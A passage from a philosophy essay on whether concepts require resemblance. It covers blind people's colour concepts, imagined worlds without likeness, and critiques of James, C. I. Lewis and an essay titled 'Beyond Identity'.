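These studies refute the version of premise 4 on which a person needs similar colour qualia to have colour concepts. People born blind can think of many things as red, know how red relates to other colours, and draw sound conclusions about the colours of things they have never come across. However, as Marmor points out, they lack sighted people's ability to pick out the things a colour name applies to.

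But blind people have many other experiences that resemble one another. A blind girl who learns about red from conversation has to recognise the word whenever she hears it, and it presumably sounds much the same to her each time. She knows tomatoes by their shape, smell and taste. This evidence therefore doesn't count against a broader version of premise 4, on which a learner needs similar qualia of *some* kind.

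A defender of the premise might also suggest that similarities in another sense replace the missing similarities in colour. *How the Blind Hear Colour* (2019) describes a test in which blind and sighted people matched colour names with musical tones. Both groups tended to give lighter colours higher tones. But sighted people gave red a higher tone than green, while blind people didn't distinguish the two by tone. Blind people generally know that red and green are very different, so they can't be relying on an order of tones alone. The study attributes their matches to what they know about the words.

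Blind people also learn about colour from people who can see. Like Putnam with elms, they rely on someone else having noticed the likeness. A community in which everyone was blind could develop general knowledge about light, but would probably not invent our concept of red. Its members could build instruments that measured light and announced the results aloud, much as people have built instruments to detect X-rays, which nobody can see. But two surfaces can look the same red while reflecting quite different mixtures of wavelengths, because human eyes have only three types of colour receptor. Without knowing about such eyes, the community would have little reason to group those surfaces together.

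Knowing how red looks may be a separate matter, since it involves a concept of an experience rather than a kind of object. In BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019), the neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza says that blind people know what "red" means "in the same way that you know what justice means". He, Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues scanned people's brains while they listened to words, and their results suggested that blind people treat "red" more like an abstract word than like "cup". Blind people also seem to rely less on colour when thinking about objects. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in one study could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

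Still, a blind person can know something general even about how colours look, such as that red looks more like orange than like green to sighted people. If she gained her sight and saw unlabelled colour patches, she might in principle work out which was red by comparing the similarities between them with the ones she had learned, as Kawakita and colleagues' program does. In practice, nine colour names whose similarities form a rough circle would probably leave too many possible matches, and someone would have to tell her which patch was red.

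## What a world without resemblance would be like

People born blind learn about colour from words that sound much the same each time, and from speakers who can see. No experiment could remove every likeness from a person's life to find out how much of her knowledge depends on it. Philosophers have tried this in imagination, but they have imagined at least four different worlds:

- *Total unlikeness:* no two particulars are alike in any respect.
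- *Equal likeness:* every pair of particulars is exactly as alike as every other pair.
- *Likeness without law:* many things are alike, but nothing regular follows from it.
- *Unlike experiences:* things are alike, but no two experiences of them are.

These cases are easy to confuse. Identical marbles in a tray are all equally alike and hardly differ. In Kant's example of cinnabar that changes erratically, there are resemblances but no laws. Nell's tomatoes are alike, but her glimpses of them aren't. If all her other sights, sounds and smells were equally new, she would live in a world of unlike experiences.

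### Can everything be unlike everything else?

Suppose a world contains only a flash and a squeak. They are very different, but both exist, each is one thing, and each happens at some time. Each is also unlike everything else, so they are alike in that respect too. The same reasoning applies to any two things, so total unlikeness, taken literally, is impossible in a world with more than one thing.

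Things in a world without resemblance would still be alike in existing and in being unlike everything else, so a description of that world has to ignore some respects in which things are alike. One way is to count only what David Lewis called sparse properties, the few that make for real likeness, which probably don't include those two.

In a world without resemblance, no two things can share a sparse property, and their properties can't resemble one another either. The second condition is needed because different shades, such as crimson and scarlet, can be very much alike. If the flash has a brightness, nothing else can have even a much lower one, since any two degrees of brightness are alike in being brightness. Each thing therefore needs its own sort of quality, and a world with a thousand things would need a thousand sorts, each as different from the rest as colour is from pitch.

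In a world without resemblance, nothing could be spread out evenly either, because the left half of an evenly blue patch is just like the right half. A squeak that holds its pitch for a second consists of two half-seconds that sound alike. If such phases count as particulars, nothing could last without turning into something completely different.

Kant restricted likeness differently, removing it in content but not in space and time. His world is much easier to describe, since the flash and the squeak can each last a second. But it probably leaves more likeness than the restriction to sparse properties does, because duration is a quantity that physicists measure and so has a good claim to be sparse.

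David Lewis held that things belong to one world only if they are some distance apart in space or time. Three things make three pairs, and the distances within those pairs are alike in being distances. On his theory, a world without likeness even in space and time could therefore contain at most two things, unless each pair had its own kind of distance. Total unlikeness seems coherent if it concerns only the qualities of things, but if it extends to space and time, it describes something more like a collection of separate worlds.

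### Unlikeness under rival theories

A believer in universals would say that each universal in this world has just one instance. There would then be no likeness for universals to explain, although each could still have had more instances. Instantiation itself might still seem to recur, because the flash instantiates brightness and the squeak instantiates its pitch. If instantiation is a universal, as Russell's reasoning suggests, total unlikeness is impossible. Armstrong can avoid this result because he doesn't count the tie between a thing and its universal as a further universal.

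Trope theorists can describe a world without resemblance most easily. In such a world, each thing has its own tropes, and no trope resembles any other. The natures of tropes determine whether they resemble each other, so nothing else is needed to make them unlike.

Resemblance nominalists have more difficulty. On their view, the flash is bright because it resembles other bright things, so if there are none, it is unclear what makes it bright. Rodriguez-Pereyra can answer that it resembles bright things in other possible worlds. But then a world without resemblance could have qualities only because other worlds contain things like those in it.

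A nominalist who appeals only to actual things cannot give such an answer. Demirli accepts that particulars have no qualities apart from their resemblance to one another. But a world in which nothing has any quality is surely different from one in which each thing has its own quality, and Demirli's theory cannot distinguish the two. This is a reason to doubt the theory, since the flash and the squeak were easy to describe.

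### What the inhabitants could do

An author who imagines a world without resemblance can name the flash "Ada" and the squeak "Bob", count them as two things, and reason that if one of them is bright and Bob isn't, then Ada is. She also knows some general facts about this world, such as that no two things in it match. *Beyond Identity* goes too far in concluding that we could have no knowledge about such a universe, since the paper's own description of it is general.

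But her words and thoughts are not part of the world she is describing. An inhabitant would be in a much worse position.

- **Naming.** "Ada" is useful only if someone can say it again, and no two noises in this world are alike.
- **Counting.** Someone who counts takes the same step repeatedly, and no step could be like the one before. There would still be two things, or ten, but nobody could count them.
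- **Logic.** Nothing would both be and not be bright. But to infer that it will rain from "if the barometer falls, it will rain" and "the barometer is falling", a thinker has to have the same thought about the barometer twice.
- **Memory.** A trace of the flash need not look like a flash, but it must stay much as it is from one moment to the next, and nothing here does.
- **Prediction.** Nothing that has happened would be a guide to anything else.

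That leaves knowledge of single facts. An inhabitant might be aware of the flash for as long as it lasted. James thought a mind could conceive a thing simply as "this", without knowing anything more about it, but only if it could identify the thing again. C. I. Lewis would not have counted bare awareness as knowledge. But Chalmers thinks a person can form a concept of a quality moments before dying, so on his view the inhabitant might know for an instant that things look *like this*, though she could not use that knowledge or even remember having had it.

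### William James on a world with as many kinds as things

In the last chapter of *The Principles of Psychology*, William James imagined a less extreme world, in which all things differ and there are as many kinds as there are things. He was trying to explain why logic is so useful. A man who identifies a mushroom as a death cap, and knows that death caps contain a certain poison that destroys the liver, can reason through this chain of kinds to what would happen if he ate it. In James's imagined world he could not begin, because each new mushroom would be a kind of its own. James adds that even if someone could place a new thing under an old kind, nothing would follow, because the properties in that world would have no further properties from which he could infer anything.

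James then describes a second world, in which countless things are of the same kind but none stays that way for long. A thinker there could classify a mushroom and draw the right conclusion, but the mushroom would have become something else by the time he finished.

James supposes that people in both worlds would know the laws of logic as well as we do but would have no practical use for them. They would know these laws because, he thinks, the laws come from comparing meanings. In his view, anyone who thinks about what the words mean can see that whatever has an attribute also has the attributes of that attribute, regardless of how things behave.

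This is plausible only because James removes likeness from things but not from minds. His thinkers can mean the same by "white" from one minute to the next and recognise that each link in a chain of kinds is the same sort of link as the one before. If their thoughts were as unlike one another as the mushrooms are, they would be no better off than people in a world of total unlikeness. But his example shows that a lack of kinds among things would not by itself destroy logical thought. Pure mathematics could also survive, since James thought it too depends only on comparison.

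### Every pair equally alike

In the card game Dobble, which Americans know as Spot It!, each card has eight pictures on it, and any two cards have exactly one picture in common. A smaller version needs only seven cards with three pictures each:

| Card | Pictures |
|---|---|
| 1 | anchor, bell, cactus |
| 2 | anchor, dog, egg |
| 3 | anchor, fish, ghost |
| 4 | bell, dog, fish |
| 5 | bell, egg, ghost |
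| 6 | cactus, dog, ghost |
| 7 | cactus, egg, fish |

No two cards are more alike in their pictures than any other two, yet a child can easily learn to pick out the three with an anchor. Suppose every card with an anchor smells of mint, every card with a bell smells of smoke, and each of the other pictures has its own smell. Any two cards now share one picture and one smell, so the pairs are still equally alike. But after smelling two of the anchor cards, the child can predict that the third will smell of mint.

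A world where all things are equally alike overall is thus coherent, and it would still allow naming, counting, logic, memory, prediction and knowledge of single facts. Equal likeness would harm only a learner who had nothing but overall likeness to go by, such as the child in Quine's example, to whom everything is equally similar.

A stricter version would require every pair to be equally alike in *every* respect. If the things differ, there can't be many of them. The most points that can all be the same distance apart is two on a line, three on a flat sheet and four in ordinary space. In general, *n* equally distant points need *n* − 1 dimensions. Colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so if a three-dimensional map represents them correctly, at most four colours could all be equally unlike one another. A world of many equally unlike things would need almost as many dimensions as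 things, which brings it very close to total unlikeness.

The other possibility is that everything is exactly alike. The philosopher Max Black imagined a universe that contains only two spheres with all the same qualities. Someone who imagines them can count them but can't name just one of them, because any description that fits one also fits the other. Prediction would be trivially easy in a world of such spheres, since each new one would be just like the last. General knowledge would still be possible there, but it could be pointless, because concepts would have little use if they never separated one thing from another.

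### Likeness without law

If the things around a learner are lawless, like Kant's cinnabar, but she herself is not, she can still name lumps of ore, count them, reason about them and remember them. She can know that this lump is red, and even that most of the lumps she has seen were heavy, but she can't predict anything about the next one.

But her brain is part of the world too, so the disorder would presumably affect it as well. Memory depends on a regular connection between what someone experiences and what she later recalls. If anything could follow anything, she might see a red lump and a moment later seem to remember a thunderstorm. She would have no reliable way to use "red" twice for the same colour, even though red things would still be alike. Complete lawlessness would therefore prevent her from forming lasting concepts almost as effectively as total unlikeness.

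C. I. Lewis argued at the end of *Mind and the World Order* that experience could not fail to have some order. Wagner explains that Lewis therefore rejected Kant's problem of how concepts that don't come from experience can apply to it, and Hume's problem of how the past can guide the future. Lewis thought both problems rest on the mistaken assumption that a complete lack of order is conceivable.

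He expressed the order that knowledge needs in three principles, which Benjamin and Roth (2022), in *Mind and the World-Order by C.I. Lewis*, summarise:

- *Association:* it can't be true that everything identifiable in experience is "equally associated with every other" such thing.
- *Analysis:* where events seem random, we can find order by dividing them into simpler elements, considering a larger whole, or ignoring irrelevant features.
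- *Revision:* predictions based on past frequencies can't fail in general, because whatever is still in the future will later be part of someone's past, and people can correct their estimates as they go.

The principle of association is convincing for physical objects. As Benjamin and Roth explain, Lewis thought that a penny's being round involves a pattern of appearances, such as looking elliptical from one side and round from above. If any appearance could follow any other, there would be no such patterns, and nobody could identify a penny. Even Kant's cinnabar has to stay in one piece long enough for someone to lift it. So for objects, likeness without law is coherent only if the disorder is partial.

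Lewis's principle doesn't prove that any two things are alike. If a flash and a squeak happen together and neither ever happens again, each is perfectly associated with the other and with nothing else. So the principle could be true in a world where no two things were alike. Lewis would presumably reply that the flash is not *identifiable*, since his qualia have to be repeatable and recognisable, but then he has assumed likeness from the start.

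Coin tosses illustrate the principle of analysis. Single tosses seem random, but the share of heads in each thousand tosses is always close to half. But someone who looks hard enough can find a pattern in any series of past events, just as some curve passes through any set of points on a graph. Finding one doesn't tell her which pattern will continue. According to Benjamin and Roth, Lewis thought that we mostly impose uniformity on the world by the way we classify things. If we could impose uniformity on anything, it would give us no reason to expect one thing rather than another.

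The principle of revision is not guaranteed to hold. Suppose a plant bears one sweet tomato, then ten sour ones, then a hundred sweet ones, and so on, with each run ten times as long as the last. A gardener predicts that the share of sweet tomatoes in each run will match the share she has found so far.

| Tomatoes so far | Sweet so far (her prediction) | Length of next run | Sweet in next run |
|---|---|---|---|
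| 1 | 100% | 10 | 0% |
| 11 | 9% | 100 | 100% |
| 111 | 91% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1,111 | 9% | 10,000 | 100% |

She revises her estimate after every run and is wrong by at least 90 percentage points each time. A neighbour who always predicts 50% is wrong by only 50. According to Benjamin and Roth, Lewis held that someone who keeps revising must do better than someone who doesn't, but here she does much worse.

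Lewis could answer that she should notice the pattern in the runs. She should, but other series would defeat her new method. For any fixed rule that predicts whether the next tomato will be sweet, we can describe a plant on which each tomato is the opposite of what the rule predicts. The tomatoes on that plant follow a pattern, but it won't help anyone who relies on the rule.

Cheng (1969), in *Concluding Remarks on Lewis' "A Priori Analytical" Justification of Induction*, reduces Lewis's argument to a syllogism: if something exists, we can make some true empirical generalisation; something exists; therefore we can make one. The first premise is nearly empty if any generalisation counts, since "everything is a flash" is true of a world containing only one flash. If the generalisation must be useful for prediction, the premise is doubtful, as the gardener's case suggests.

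Benjamin and Roth end their account with Lewis's claim that an orderly world is just one that contains objective facts and things we can apprehend, and that the only conceivable alternative is that nothing exists. This claim overlooks the mere sensations that Kant allowed for. A world of such sensations would still contain something, though nothing that Lewis would call a thing.

### Experiences that never match

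Extending Nell's condition to all her senses raises the same difficulty as total unlikeness. Her experiences would all still belong to her and last for some time, so only their felt qualities could have nothing in common. Even this is hard to imagine. When she looked at a clear sky, the left half of her view could not look like the right half. The feeling of recognising something and the sound of her own voice in her head would also have to be new each time.

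Whether a world without resemblance between experiences is coherent depends on what makes two experiences alike. Shoemaker holds that it is their tendency to make a person aware of likenesses between objects. If so, a woman whose experiences were never alike could not become aware of those likenesses through her experiences. If resemblance is instead separate from what experiences do, nothing obvious prevents her from sorting tomatoes, recognising words, counting and predicting the weather as well as anyone. Parts of her brain would respond to similar things in similar ways, while her feelings varied independently. She could also remember that it rained yesterday, but remembering it would not feel like the earlier experience.

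C. I. Lewis would deny that a person in such a world could know anything about the objects around her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, he held that people can interpret what they sense only if they can class it with "qualitatively similar" contents that have been useful for prediction in the past. To judge that a penny is round, for example, she would have to recognise its look as one that has gone with round things before. She could not do this in a world without resemblance, because every look would be entirely new.

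But another part of Lewis's theory weakens this argument. He points out that two people can agree to meet in an hour even if the hour feels long to one and short to the other, because they both mean sixty minutes. They share a concept, and their feelings don't have to match. Similarly, one woman could mean sixty minutes by "an hour" on both Monday and Tuesday, even if the hour feels quite different on each day. She does need some way to recognise the clock, but Lewis gives no separate reason why she must do this by a feeling.

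The remaining disagreement is about what knowledge requires. Some philosophers think a person knows there is a tomato in front of her if her belief is true and reliably formed. By that standard, this woman knows many single facts, and general ones too. Others think she also needs a reason she can find within her own experience. She would find few such reasons, because nothing about how the tomato looks would connect it with anything she had met before, so she would be reliably right with little idea why.

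### The Identity Dust Universe

*Beyond Identity* uses an imagined universe to argue that unique particulars could never add up to likeness. Its argument about the "Identity Dust Universe" has four steps:

1. Suppose that reality consists, at bottom, of simple items, each with its own unique identity.
2. Identity has no degrees, since A either is B or isn't.
3. So no two of these items can be more alike than any other two.
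4. But some qualities are more alike than others. Purple, for example, is like red and blue in a way that it isn't like yellow and green. So unique simple items can't be what reality consists of.

The essay first describes total unlikeness, a reality with nothing to link its contents into types, but by the third step it is describing equal likeness. Total unlikeness implies equal likeness, because every pair is alike to the same degree, namely not at all. The Dobble cards show that the reverse doesn't hold, so there could still be types and general terms even if no pair were more alike than any other.

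More importantly, the second step doesn't lead to the third. Identity has no degrees in our world either. Two apples of the same shade are definitely two apples, yet they match in color. A thing's unique identity makes it distinct from everything else, but doesn't determine how similar it is to other things.

Things can also be more or less alike even when each of their features is either present or absent. Suppose one soup contains carrots, onions and leeks, a second contains onions, leeks and peas, and a third contains leeks, peas and beans. The first soup shares two ingredients with the second but only one with the third, so it is more like the second.

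The essay rules out this reply by making its items simple. A simple quality has no ingredients, so it can't share any with another quality. Hume raised this difficulty about blue and green, and it is the strongest part of the argument. The essay is also right to reject the proposal that similarities are "blurred" identities. Blurring can merge red and blue dots into purple only if purple is already suitably related to both, so the proposal presupposes the likeness it is supposed to explain.

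Simple things can still stand in relations that have degrees. An instant has no parts, yet noon is closer to one o'clock than to midnight, and nobody explains this by finding something that noon and one o'clock share and midnight lacks. The comparison with likeness is imperfect, because distance in time depends on when the instants are, whereas likeness depends on what the qualities are. The essay assumes that similarity must *consist* in something, but Hume and many trope theorists would reply that purple and blue are alike simply because of what each of them is.

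### General qualities first

The essay's own solution is that general qualities, such as being visual or being purple, are more basic than particular shades, which arise when a mind makes distinctions within them. Two shades of purple are alike because both are distinctions within the same general quality. This resembles the view that red things share a universal, except that here the general quality is more basic than the precise one.

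One argument for the proposal is that nobody has ever found a fully precise colour, because there is always another colour between any two. Even if that is true, colours could still be precise, just as one half is a definite number even though there is always another fraction between any two fractions.

Degrees of likeness are harder to explain. Nesting general qualities inside one another, like folders, isn't enough. Two shades would then be more alike the smaller the folder they shared, which can't be right for three evenly spaced shades. The middle shade is equally close to both neighbours, and they are less close to each other. If the middle shade shares a small folder with only one neighbour, it comes out closer to that one. If all three share the smallest folder, the outer two come out as close to each other as either is to the middle one.

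The essay solves the problem by allowing general qualities to overlap, so that one quality can cover the first and second shades and another the second and third. This works only if no quality covers just the first and third, since otherwise all three pairs would be equally alike again. The natural explanation for why there is no such quality is that the second shade lies between the other two. That is a fact about how close the shades are, so the likeness of particular shades seems to determine which general qualities there are, not the reverse.

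The essay also suggests that two qualities are alike to the degree that they share a purpose. It points out that different senses serve different purposes and feel different. But a person can learn that a coin is round by sight or by touch, and the look of roundness is nothing like the feel of it. Someone could reply that the two senses also have many purposes they don't share. Testing the suggestion would require a way to count purposes, which raises the same problem as counting properties.

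This doesn't prove that general qualities can't come first, but they explain likeness no better than basic resemblance does, and they require a much more unusual account of reality.

### Must things be alike, or must we only believe it?

The arguments from Kant's to the one in *Beyond Identity* all start from the fact that people have concepts and infer what must be true if they do. Philosophers call such arguments *transcendental*. In "Transcendental Arguments" (1968), the Canadian philosopher Barry Stroud objected to using them against sceptics. If someone argues that we could not think or speak unless a certain condition held, a sceptic can usually reply that we need only *believe* that it holds, or that the world need only look as if it does.

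Stroud argued that closing this gap would require something like the principle that a statement has meaning only if we can find out whether it is true. But anyone who accepts that principle can use it to answer the sceptic directly, without the long argument about what thought requires.

Applied to resemblance, the objection is that concepts may require only that people think things are alike. James imagined such a case, in which a mind finds sameness in a world that is constantly changing.

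According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, Lewis thought that the proper method of philosophy is reflective, not transcendental, and brings out the criteria already implicit in how people think and act. If so, his argument about order may show only what we are prepared to count as a thing, and Stroud would have no reason to dispute that. But Lewis's claim that the only alternative to order is that nothing exists goes much further. To defend it, he would probably have to rely on his pragmatism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he accepted Peirce's test, which limits meaning to what makes a verifiable difference in experience. This test is very close to the principle that Stroud thought such arguments tacitly depend on.

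Kant has a different answer, since his claim is about appearances, not things as they are apart from any mind. But faulty memory can still make an appearance seem to match an earlier one when it doesn't.

Stroud's objection therefore works against any attempt to prove from our concepts that the things around us are alike. It is less effective against the more limited conclusion that some of our responses are alike. Suppose the child is wrong about every likeness she thinks she sees. She still takes the ball and the mitten to be alike, and later the mitten and the tomato. These are mistakes of the same kind, which she would not be making if nothing about her were the same on both occasions. So a sceptic who says that people only *take* things to be alike, and do so repeatedly, has already admitted that some of their responses are alike.

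A sceptic could still say that the child has only one such thought, along with a false memory of having had others. A single thought doesn't have to resemble anything, so the limited conclusion doesn't apply to her, only to thinkers who really do take things to be alike more than once. Even for them, it requires only that their responses function alike, which they can do without feeling the same.
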